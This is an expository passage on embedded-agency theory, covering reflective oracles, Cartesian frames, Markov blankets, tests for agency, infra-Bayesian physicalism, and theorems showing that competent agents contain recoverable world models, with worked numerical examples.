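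Thompson sampling solves the problem by adding exploration. The agent draws a hypothesis, acts on it for the length of its effective planning horizon, and then draws another. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, 459 steps cover 99% of the discounted future. If all players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments computable with $O$, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response converges to 1. This holds in any computable game, repeated or not, even if the players don't know at the start that others exist. With the right choice of oracle, their policies are limit-computable.

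This equilibrium is weaker than one might want. The players generally do not learn what would happen in situations they never reach, so their plans for those situations may be poor. As with a single agent, players who ruined themselves while exploring can also meet the standard.

The same class also helps with Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Its designers assumed, without giving an example, that its actual policy was among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{P}^O$ contains such a policy. The designers needed a further condition to show that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally, and Wyeth and colleagues leave it open. Roughly, the condition is that taking an action the agent would not normally take does not make its predictions of its own behaviour a much worse guide to value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that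 this condition fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures.

### What the solution takes for granted

Many games have several equilibria, and the oracle determines which one the agents play. Suppose two drivers each pick a side of the road and get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise. The calculation used for matching pennies now has three consistent answers: both drive on the left, both drive on the right, or each picks at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle produces it. Whether the drivers coordinate, and on which side, therefore depends on the choice of oracle rather than on their own reasoning.

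All the players must also consult the same oracle. If one driver's oracle selects the left and the other's selects the right, the drivers crash even though each oracle is self-consistent. Even in a repeated game, they are not guaranteed to learn to coordinate, because the convergence theorems apply only if each player's policy is in the class that the others consider. Every policy is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes all of them computable. A player with a different oracle may therefore follow a policy to which the others assign zero probability.

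Wyeth and colleagues admit that this critical assumption is hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easiest to defend when an agent uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment. In that case, the environment has to belong to the class but doesn't have to consult the oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects to a different feature, the oracle's freedom to assign the missing probability as it likes. Programs that never halt then contribute arbitrary forecasts to the Bayesian mixture. Its replacement oracle answers questions about only one thing, a universal mixture of programs that may consult that oracle, and it leaves the missing probability out. In exchange, all agents must share a single prior. They may also make only a limited number of oracle calls per action,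 so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The paper itself does not consider the original defect serious for prediction in computable environments.

Neither kind of oracle gives a finite agent a way to predict another finite agent in the time available. The convergence theorems give no rate, and limit-computability gives no bound on the error at any stage. Fallenstein and colleagues give a constructive method for a finite set of queries, provided that the programs in it query the oracle only about one another and make a bounded number of calls. With $n$ queries and at most $B$ calls per program, computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with $n(2B+1)$ players gives the oracle's answers. The contrary program requires a game with three players, and a hundred queries with up to ten calls per program require 2,100 players. A Bayesian mixture over all programs involves infinitely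 many queries, so this method cannot be used to run the agents in the convergence theorems.

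## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Agents that share a reflective oracle can appear in each other's hypotheses, but each still has an action and an observation at every step, and someone has to decide which physical events count as those. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has no action or observation channels. A complete physical description of her world would list particles without marking which ones belong to Emmy or encode her beliefs. Researchers have tried to define the boundary starting from choices, statistics, beliefs and experiments, and their answers do not always pick out the same systems.

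### Cartesian frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proposes starting from the set of all possible worlds and adding the agent's point of view afterwards. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of worlds $W$ as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is the set of options the agent can freely choose, $E$ is the set of possible environment states, and the operation $\cdot$ assigns a world $a \cdot e$ to each pair of an option $a$ and an environment state $e$. A frame is therefore a table with options as rows, environment states as columns and worlds as entries.

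Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a person who may or may not carry an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ |

A property of the world is a set $S$ of worlds. The agent can ensure $S$ if some row lies entirely inside it:

$$\exists a \in A\;\; \forall e \in E:\; a \cdot e \in S.$$

The agent can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$, and it controls $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it. The person controls whether there is an umbrella. The person can also ensure staying dry, $\{ur, us, ns\}$, by carrying one, but can't ensure getting wet, because the sun may shine. The person can't ensure having an umbrella exactly when it rains, $\{ur, ns\}$, because no row lies inside that set.

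Now suppose the person can look out of the window before leaving. The four worlds stay the same, but the table gains two rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ |

The person can now ensure $\{ur, ns\}$. The table has only gained more options, with nothing in it to represent eyes or a window, and Garrabrant accordingly defines observation without a sensor. A property $S$ is observable if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ if $S$ holds and the same result as $a_1$ if it does not. Rain is observable in the larger table but not in the original one.

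No agent can both observe and control the same property, provided the environment has at least one state. Suppose that in some column $e$, option $a_0$ makes $S$ true and $a_1$ makes it false. If $S$ were observable, the agent would also have the option "$a_1$ if $S$ holds, otherwise $a_0$". In column $e$, this option would make $S$ false if $S$ were true, and true if $S$ were false. The same contradiction arises for a program that does the opposite of what it predicts it will do. So an observable property depends only on the column, not on the agent's choice.

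Dividing the same situation differently can change what the agent controls. If we swap the rows and columns of the original table, the weather becomes the agent and the umbrella becomes part of its environment. The agent now controls whether it rains. If we keep the person as the agent but record only whether the person ends up dry, the rows read "dry, dry" and "wet, dry", and the person no longer controls anything. Garrabrant gets a similar result by adding a column in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. Every option leads to the same world in that column. The agent can't prevent any property that holds in the meteor world or ensure any that doesn't, so it controls nothing.

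The theory's main weakness as an account of what makes something an agent is that it compares ways of dividing agent from environment without selecting one. Garrabrant points out that the mathematics treats the two symmetrically, so nothing in it favours calling the person, rather than the weather, the agent. Whoever writes the table must also know the agent's options beforehand, and in a deterministic universe only one row ever happens. The theory is more useful for relating agents to each other. Garrabrant and colleagues use it, for instance, to describe a sales department as a subagent of a corporation. But a frame has no probabilities, so it does not represent anyone's beliefs.

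### Markov blankets

Karl Friston's free energy principle looks for the boundary in the statistics of a physical system. Divide the system's variables into external ones $\eta$, internal ones $\mu$, and two groups between them, sensory $s$ and active $a$. The middle groups form a Markov blanket if the inside and the outside are independent once we know the values of the blanket. In the version that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, discuss, this has to hold in the system's stationary distribution, the probabilities that stay the same as time passes:

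$$p(\eta, s, a, \mu) = p(\eta \mid s, a)\; p(\mu \mid s, a)\; p(s, a).$$

According to the principle, the internal states of such a system appear to perform something close to approximate Bayesian inference about the external states.

A stone lies in a field where the sun is out half the time. Its surface is warm when the sun is out and cool when it isn't, with 90% reliability. Its core matches its surface with 90% reliability, whether or not the sun is out. The surface is then a Markov blanket with no active variables. If the core is warm, the sun is out with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. One could say that a warm core encodes an 82% belief in sunshine, although the stone need not do anything except warm up. Anyone who knows the joint distribution can do the calculation. The formula also stays the same if the external state $\eta$ and the internal state $\mu$ trade places, so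 by the same reasoning the sun being out would encode an 82% belief that the core is warm.

Friston's theory also makes assumptions about how the variables change over time, and the technical dispute is about whether these are enough. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, argue that the step from a Markov blanket to Bayesian inference is not sufficiently justified. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that of the critics' points "some are correct and none confound" the principle. They discuss which influences between variables a blanket permits and when the gradients of free energy vanish.

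Virgo and colleagues describe a related difficulty with a later formulation, in which the blanket may not be a causal boundary. The earlier formulation let external variables affect internal ones only through the blanket, but the later one assumes only that the stationary distribution factorises. Variables that are independent in that sense may still influence each other directly.

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. A Markov blanket was originally a device for simplifying inference in a statistical model, and they argue that finding one in a model does not establish a real boundary in the world. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that there is a continuum between treating blankets as modelling devices and treating them as real boundaries, but this does not settle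 where on the continuum the stone's blanket belongs.

### Interpretation maps

Virgo and colleagues start with a physical system whose inputs are already known and ask whether its internal states could be interpreted as beliefs. The system, which they call a "machine", has a set of states $Y$ and a set of inputs $S$, and it moves from state $y$ to state $y'$ on input $s$ with probability $\gamma(y' \mid y, s)$. An interpretation consists of a model $\phi(s \mid h)$, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis $h$, and an interpretation map $\psi(h \mid y)$, which gives the probability that the system is interpreted as assigning to $h$ when in state $y$.

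The interpretation is consistent if the physical changes match Bayes' rule. For finite sets, this means that whenever $\gamma(y' \mid y, s) > 0$,

$$\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h) = \psi_S(s \mid y)\,\psi(h \mid y') \quad\text{for every } h,$$

where $\psi_S(s \mid y) = \sum_{h} \psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h)$ is the supposed forecast of the input. The left-hand side is prior times likelihood. The right-hand side is the probability of the input times the belief assigned to the new state, which therefore has to be the posterior. (A more general version allows the hidden state to change between inputs, like the state in a POMDP.)

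One of their examples is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one on input +1 and goes down by one on input −1. Suppose the hypotheses are that 75% of inputs are +1 and that 75% are −1. Then the following map is consistent:

$$\psi(h_{+} \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{1 + 3^k}.$$

At $k = 1$ the counter assigns probability 0.75 to $h_+$, and another +1 should raise this to 0.9. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The forecast probability of +1 is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the right-hand side is 0.625 × 0.9, which is also 0.5625.

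But the same counter is equally consistent with the two hypotheses from the fair-coin example, 2/3 and 1/3. Under those hypotheses, its confidence at $k = 2$ is 80% instead of 90%. Any other bias would work too. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's internal dynamics do not determine which interpretation is correct, but they suggest that a designer's intention or an evolutionary history might. They also consider it an advantage that the condition does not mention the real environment, because a reasoner can then have beliefs that are consistent but false. The free energy principle, in contrast, appears to derive the system's model from the actual stationary distribution.

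Every machine has at least one interpretation, because we can always choose a single hypothesis $h$ and give the inputs any probabilities. Then $\psi$ is always 1, both sides of the condition equal $\phi(s \mid h)$, and the condition holds whatever the machine does. Under this interpretation, the stone is a reasoner that is certain of one theory and never learns. To exclude such cases, we have to require that different states stand for different beliefs.

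That requirement is too strict for noisy systems. Suppose every input can move the machine from any state to any other, even if most of these moves are extremely improbable. Take a state $y$ and an input $s$ to which the forecast gives positive probability. The left-hand side of the condition does not depend on $y'$, so $\psi(h \mid y')$ has to be the same for every $y'$, which means that all states represent the same belief. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to an arbitrary value therefore no longer counts as learning anything, although it is almost as useful as before.

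The condition also allows the machine to move to any state after an input that its supposed belief rules out, because Bayes' rule does not define a posterior after an event of probability zero. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, which might solve the problem of noise, but they do not provide one. They call their machines reasoners rather than agents because the machines do not act.

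### Testing whether a system adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it goes where it intended only with probability $p = 0.75$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

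$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

If we move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$ and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, it switches to the left, because choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. Making the ice so slippery that $p = 0.25$, with the cheese back at $q = 0.9$, has the same effect. The mouse's policy depends on both $p$ and $q$, which is evidence that the mouse is an agent.

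A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

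The test draws the boundary in unexpected places. A thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, but the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, the process that trains a reinforcement learning policy is an agent, but the resulting frozen policy usually isn't. A frozen system that can adjust when told about the change could still pass, since Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans are easy to inform.

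These distinctions can affect a safety analysis. Earlier work proposed training a recommender system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such a model to data on past users. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommendations, both the fitted model and the recommender's policy would have been different. The system then adapts to how people can be influenced, so the earlier conclusion that it is safe no longer follows.

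The algorithm makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. For example, in an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it does not know, and both have the same utility function, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Its results also depend on the list of variables. If the list omits a decision, the algorithm labels the effects of that decision as decisions, and if it omits a goal, the algorithm labels the causes of that goal as goals. The experimenter therefore needs to divide the world into variables, with a way to measure and change each one, before looking for agents. Cartesian frames also depend on how one describes the world, but with the algorithm, an experiment can at least show that the stone is not an agent under a given description.

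### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Another approach is to drop the boundary and treat the agent as something the world computes. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring describe an environment that runs the agent's program and may modify it at any step. The designer chooses only the initial program, subject to a limit on its length, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility. This theory has no permanent boundary around the agent, but it calculates expected utility using the probabilities of a designer who is outside the world.

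*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, puts this kind of description into the agent's own beliefs. AIXI's hypotheses predict one stream of observations, so they give the agent that receives it a special status in every possible world. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the state of the physical universe together with the outputs of computations. One hypothesis could describe the universe in terms of particles and another in terms of fields, and neither needs a variable for "what I see".

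The agent then has to find out where in the universe it is. Kosoy and Appel use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to work out, roughly, which computations the universe runs under a given hypothesis. If a pocket calculator is multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, its display would be different if the product were different, but a stone next to it would look the same. It is therefore natural to say that only the calculator runs the multiplication. The agent can look for its own program in the same way, and it is located wherever the universe runs that program.

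This is why the theory needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses instead of ordinary Bayesian ones. To consider how the display would change with the product, the agent needs Knightian uncertainty about the product. With ordinary hypotheses, the bridge transform implies that nearly every program is always running, even in a stone. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future actions, to consider what would follow from each.

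The drawback of a physicalist agent is that its preferences must satisfy what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent can never regard running an additional computation as a change for the worse. Most people would prefer that a computer not simulate a person in severe pain. A physicalist agent can regard this simulation as worthless, but not as worse than no simulation, so it has no reason to prevent it.

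In a later note on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the author describes this conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution the author knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion, but the author still considered the theory the best guess at how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The problem is serious for alignment because an AI system built this way could not fully represent the preferences of people who want some things never to happen.

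## Recovering a world-model from an agent's behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' mouse changes direction when the experimenter moves the cheese, so an observer can learn something about where the cheese is from the mouse's choices. If an agent is competent at enough tasks, an observer might be able to work out how its whole environment behaves from its choices alone. If so, any agent that capable would have to contain a world-model, however its designers had built it.

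Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent must have a world-model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting has no need to store a description of it. Reinforcement learning has a similar division between model-based agents, which learn to predict the effects of their actions and plan with those predictions, and model-free agents, which learn directly which actions work. Model-free agents now perform well across a wide range of tasks. Two older theorems fall short of proving that even model-free agents must have world-models, although they seem to prove it.

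### Beliefs that fit the choices

Leonard Savage's representation theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), applies to any agent whose preferences among all possible acts obey certain axioms of rationality, such as transitivity. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and its preferences determine a single probability distribution over the states of the world.

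Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another pays a dollar if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. If an agent prefers the rain ticket when fewer than 70 of the balls are red and the urn ticket when more than 70 are, it behaves as if the probability of rain were 0.7.

Savage's theorem finds probabilities that fit an agent's choices, but these may differ from the actual probabilities, such as a 0.1 chance of rain. They fit equally well if the agent has never learned anything about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that one may even be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. For example, if every outcome has the same utility, any behaviour maximises expected utility under any probabilities. They add that most current AI systems do not satisfy Savage's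 axioms.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby considered a system with a random state $S$. A regulator observes $S$ and produces an output $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy, $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$, and uses no unnecessary randomness. Their theorem is that such a regulator's output is a function of $S$, so the same state always produces the same output.

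*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) illustrates the proof with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome $z_1$. In the third, it tosses a coin between an output that leads to $z_1$ and one that leads to $z_3$. Outcome $z_1$ then has probability 5/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the output that leads to $z_1$, the entropy falls to zero. In general, shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy, so a regulator that minimises entropy produces the same outcome every time in a given state. If two outputs lead to that outcome, the regulator always picks the same one, because of the rule against unneeded randomness.

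This is a very weak sense of "model", because a constant is also a function of $S$. For example, if a tank's drain can empty it however hard it rains, a regulator that always leaves the drain open makes the outcome perfectly predictable and uses no randomness. It satisfies the theorem without responding to the rain at all. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that results of this kind are no evidence that an agent has an internal model. One commenter on *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* objects that the theorem does not cover an ordinary thermostat, which measures the room temperature (the outcome) and not the weather outside. Others reply that one could split the feedback loop into time steps and apply the theorem to each.

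One way to rescue Conant and Ashby's idea is to change what "model" means, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) do in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. However, the observer supplies this interpretation, as with the interpretation maps in Virgo's earlier work.

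Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the regulator's task harder. The regulator receives some data $X$, stores a summary $M$ of it, and only then receives a second input that determines which game it is playing. It has to play every game optimally while storing as little information as possible. Wentworth proves that $M$ must be equivalent to the posterior $P(S \mid X)$ if, for any two different posteriors over $S$, the best play differs in at least one game.

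The tiger problem shows why the variety of games matters. With one step left and the usual payoffs, the agent only needs to remember whether its belief that the tiger is on the left is above 0.90, below 0.10 or in between. If it learns the penalty for meeting the tiger only after it has finished listening, these thresholds could be anywhere, so it has to remember the probability itself.

### A theorem about competent agents

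Wentworth's regulator must be optimal and have no unnecessary complexity. Richens and colleagues drop the complexity requirement and, instead of optimality, require only that the agent be reasonably good at a wide range of goals.

The environment is a fully observed Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The notation $P_{ss'}(a)$ means the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.

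A sub-goal is a set of states, actions or combinations of the two that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the length of the list is the goal's depth. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the agent succeeds by completing any one. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

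The agent is a deterministic policy $\pi$ that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. For every composite goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, its chance of success must be within a factor $1-\delta$ of the best possible:

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time and $\delta = 0.5$, the agent must achieve it at least 30% of the time. This condition is only about how often the agent succeeds, not how it works, how it was trained or whether it has coherent beliefs.

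Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound shrinks as the agent fails less often or manages deeper goals. For any $\delta$ below 1, it approaches zero as $n$ grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Richens and colleagues compare recovering the world-model with planning, which derives a policy from a world-model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a world-model and a policy. They derive the world-model from the policy and the goals.

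### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof describes a way to question the agent. Pick a state $s$, an action $a$ and a possible next state $s'$, and write $p$ for the unknown probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. Then give the agent a composite goal with two branches:

- take action $a$ first, then try the transition $N$ times and have it happen at most $k$ times; or
- take some other action $b$ first, then try the transition $N$ times and have it happen more than $k$ times.

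A try consists of reaching $s$, taking action $a$ and seeing where it leads. The agent can always return to $s$ for another try, because every state is reachable from every other. It can't influence whether a try succeeds, so the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution. At best, the first branch succeeds with probability $\Pr(X \le k)$ and the second with probability $\Pr(X > k)$.

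The agent's first action commits it to one branch, so the questioner can ignore everything that follows. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes such choices as bets. When $k$ is close to $N$, "at most $k$" is nearly certain to win. As $k$ falls, "more than $k$" becomes the better bet, unless $p$ is close to zero. The questioner raises $k$ from 0 and estimates $p$ as $k^*/N$, where $k^*$ is the first value at which the agent chooses "at most". Savage's theorem also derives a probability from the point where a choice switches, but Richens and colleagues require the agent to win its bets about as often as possible, so the switch has to come near the true value.

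Suppose $p = 0.3$ and the questioner asks about 100 tries. The table shows which branch a perfect agent would choose and what an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ is allowed to choose.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Choice if $\delta = 0$ | Choice if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.30 | 0.70 | more than | more than |
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than | either |
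| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | more than | either |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | at most | either |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.37 | at most | either |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.29 | at most | at most |

The perfect agent switches at $k = 30$, so the estimate is exactly 0.30. The other agent may choose a branch as long as that branch's chance of success is at least half that of the better one, so it switches between 28 and 32, and the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32. Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ has to switch between 24 and 36.

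The theorem's error bounds are looser because the proof uses a general inequality that holds for all values of $p$, $N$ and $\delta$. Each try takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one more, so 100 tries require a depth of 201. At that depth the bound is 0.046 for $\delta = 0$ and 0.065 for $\delta = 0.5$. An agent competent only up to depth 100 can bet on 49 tries, which raises the bounds to about 0.065 and 0.092.

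The proof uses far fewer goals than the theorem's condition covers. To estimate the probability of one transition, the questioner needs about one goal for each value of $k$. Estimates for all the transitions form a complete model of the environment, which a planner could in principle use to work out how to pursue any other goal. An agent that is competent at this narrow set of bets therefore has enough knowledge for every task in the environment, although it may be unable to apply that knowledge.

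Written out in full, such a goal is still very long. For 100 tries, its two branches together list every possible order of successes and failures, about $10^{30}$ sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals with only two sequences each are enough. Cifuentes and Nayebi also extend the theorem to policies that randomise and to environments with hidden states.

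### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the error bound divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that a better proof could not provide a guarantee at this depth. The theorem concerns myopic agents, which are optimal for every goal that depends only on the next step but may fail at other goals. No procedure can extract any information about the size of a transition probability from such an agent's policy.

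The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for one-step goals, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees a myopic agent's policy therefore cannot rule out such an environment, in which $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1.

One-step goals reveal little because they make the agent compare different actions' chances of reaching the same target. It picks $a$ over $b$ whether their chances are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8, so its choice reveals at most which action is better. A bet makes the agent compare two incompatible results of the same action, so its choice depends on the absolute value of $p$. Even a bet on a single try, which has depth 3, reveals whether $p$ is above one half.

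Nayebi connects this with the problem with the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task requires coordination over several steps. The open drain keeps the tank empty whatever the weather, but it can't keep the tank full on some days and empty on others.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of random behaviour that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, using ten agents for each length. They then questioned each agent and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the average error for some of the training lengths and question depths.

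| Training steps | Questions up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions reduced the model's error up to about depth 50 and hardly at all after that, while more training reduced it throughout. To compare agents of different ability, Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, so an agent that could handle goals four times as deep yielded a model with about half the error.

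The agents did not meet the theorem's condition. At every training length and depth, the worst failure rate was 1, so there were always some goals that the agent failed completely. This makes the error bound infinite, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate.

The form of the questions may explain this. The experiment used a simpler bet, which for $p = 0.3$ would be between 100 failures in a row and $k$ successes in a row. An agent that believes $p$ is 0.33 will still bet on the successes at $k = 36$, although they are about 2,000 times less likely than the failures. Its failure rate on that goal is above 99.9%, yet the model recovered from its choices is wrong by only about 0.03. Nobody could measure this failure rate by watching the agent try, because any agent is almost certain to fail whichever way it bets. Even a run of 100 failures has a probability of only about $3 \times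 10^{-16}$. Richens and colleagues could calculate the rate because they had generated the environment.

A bigger limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates, which the questioning procedure had no access to. The errors in the recovered probabilities are about what one would expect from the training data alone. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 random steps give an average of 100 tries for each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries has a standard error of 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it does not test the claim that model-free agents have one too.

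Richens and colleagues also give a version of the theorem that suits these agents better. If the agent's policy is within a factor $1-\delta$ of the best according to its own world-model, whether or not that model is true, the same questions can be used to recover the model with the same error bound. As in Savage's theorem, the recovered beliefs may be false, but this version assumes less because the agent can plan imperfectly and the observer sees only the actions it chooses, not its ranking of all the alternatives.

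### What a competent agent need not know

The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant about rare events. In a bet on 100 tries, a perfect agent chooses "never" over "at least once" whenever $p$ is below 0.69%, so it gives the same answers for a transition with a probability of 1 in 200 as for an impossible one. A bet would need nearly 7,000 tries to force the agent to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that for any finite depth there can be improbable transitions that the agent is not required to learn. If one of those transitions is an accident, the agent can meet the theorem's condition without knowing how likely the accident is.

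The theorem does not cover irreversible events. It assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so the agent can always return to $s$ and try again. This excludes transitions that destroy the agent or remove its options, the kind of trap that made learning dangerous for AIXI. A supervisor would especially want to know what an agent believes about such traps, but no one can elicit those beliefs by asking it to bet on how often it would fall into one in 100 tries, because it could not try again after the first fall.

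The result also depends on the range of goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their proof supports this if "general" means competent at deep goals of the kind in the theorem. It does not show that developers have to build a model into the agent or train one explicitly, since model-free training might produce the same information. It also does not apply to an agent that is good at only one thing. Brooks's robots do not have to accept new goals, and neither does Kim and Lee's universal agent, which predicts its own rewards directly. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

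### Information and its use

The proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning list this paper as *General agents need world models*. The proof more directly supports the paper's other title, which has "contain" instead of "need". It shows that an observer can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy but, as Richens and colleagues make clear, not that anything inside the agent represents those probabilities or uses them to plan.

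A machine could choose its actions by looking them up in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. It would meet the theorem's condition perfectly, and the questions would recover an accurate model from it. But the machine would do no planning, because whoever compiled the table had already done it. It would not have a world-model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which excludes lookup tables. A table this large could not exist in practice, so a real agent with the same abilities must compress the information. The theorem does not determine what form the compressed information takes.

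An agent can also know more than its choices reveal. If it has a good model but plans badly, it may fail the competence condition, and then the theorem gives no guarantee about what questioning will recover. Researchers might still find the model by examining the agent's internal activity. Questioning has the advantage of not requiring access to the agent's internals. Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could use it to extract a world-model from a capable agent that understands its environment better than the supervisors do.

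Every goal in the proof refers to particular states, so the questioner needs a complete list of the environment's states before asking anything, and the agent has to understand goals in terms of those states. The method therefore recovers probabilities only within an ontology the questioner already has. If the agent divides the world into states its supervisors have no names for, they cannot ask about them.

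Even with a suitable list, the number of questions grows quickly with the size of the environment. The experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With bets on 100 tries, a search that halves the range of $k$ each time needs about seven questions per combination, or about 14,000 in all. An environment described by 20 on-off variables has about a million states and, with five actions, more than five trillion combinations.

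## Hidden state, causes, and world-models in trained networks

The agents in the recovery theorem always see which state they are in, but most real agents see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues left open what such an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. Nayebi and Cifuentes have both answered this question. Their answers look similar but require quite different things of the agent.

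### Why hidden states break the recovery argument

When the state is fully observed, the agent can return to a state, repeat an action and bet on how often the same result follows. An agent that sees only observations may return to the same observation in a different hidden state, so its repeated tries no longer measure a single probability. Nayebi points out that they measure a mixture over all the hidden states that fit the observation, and that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behaviour on every goal of limited depth.

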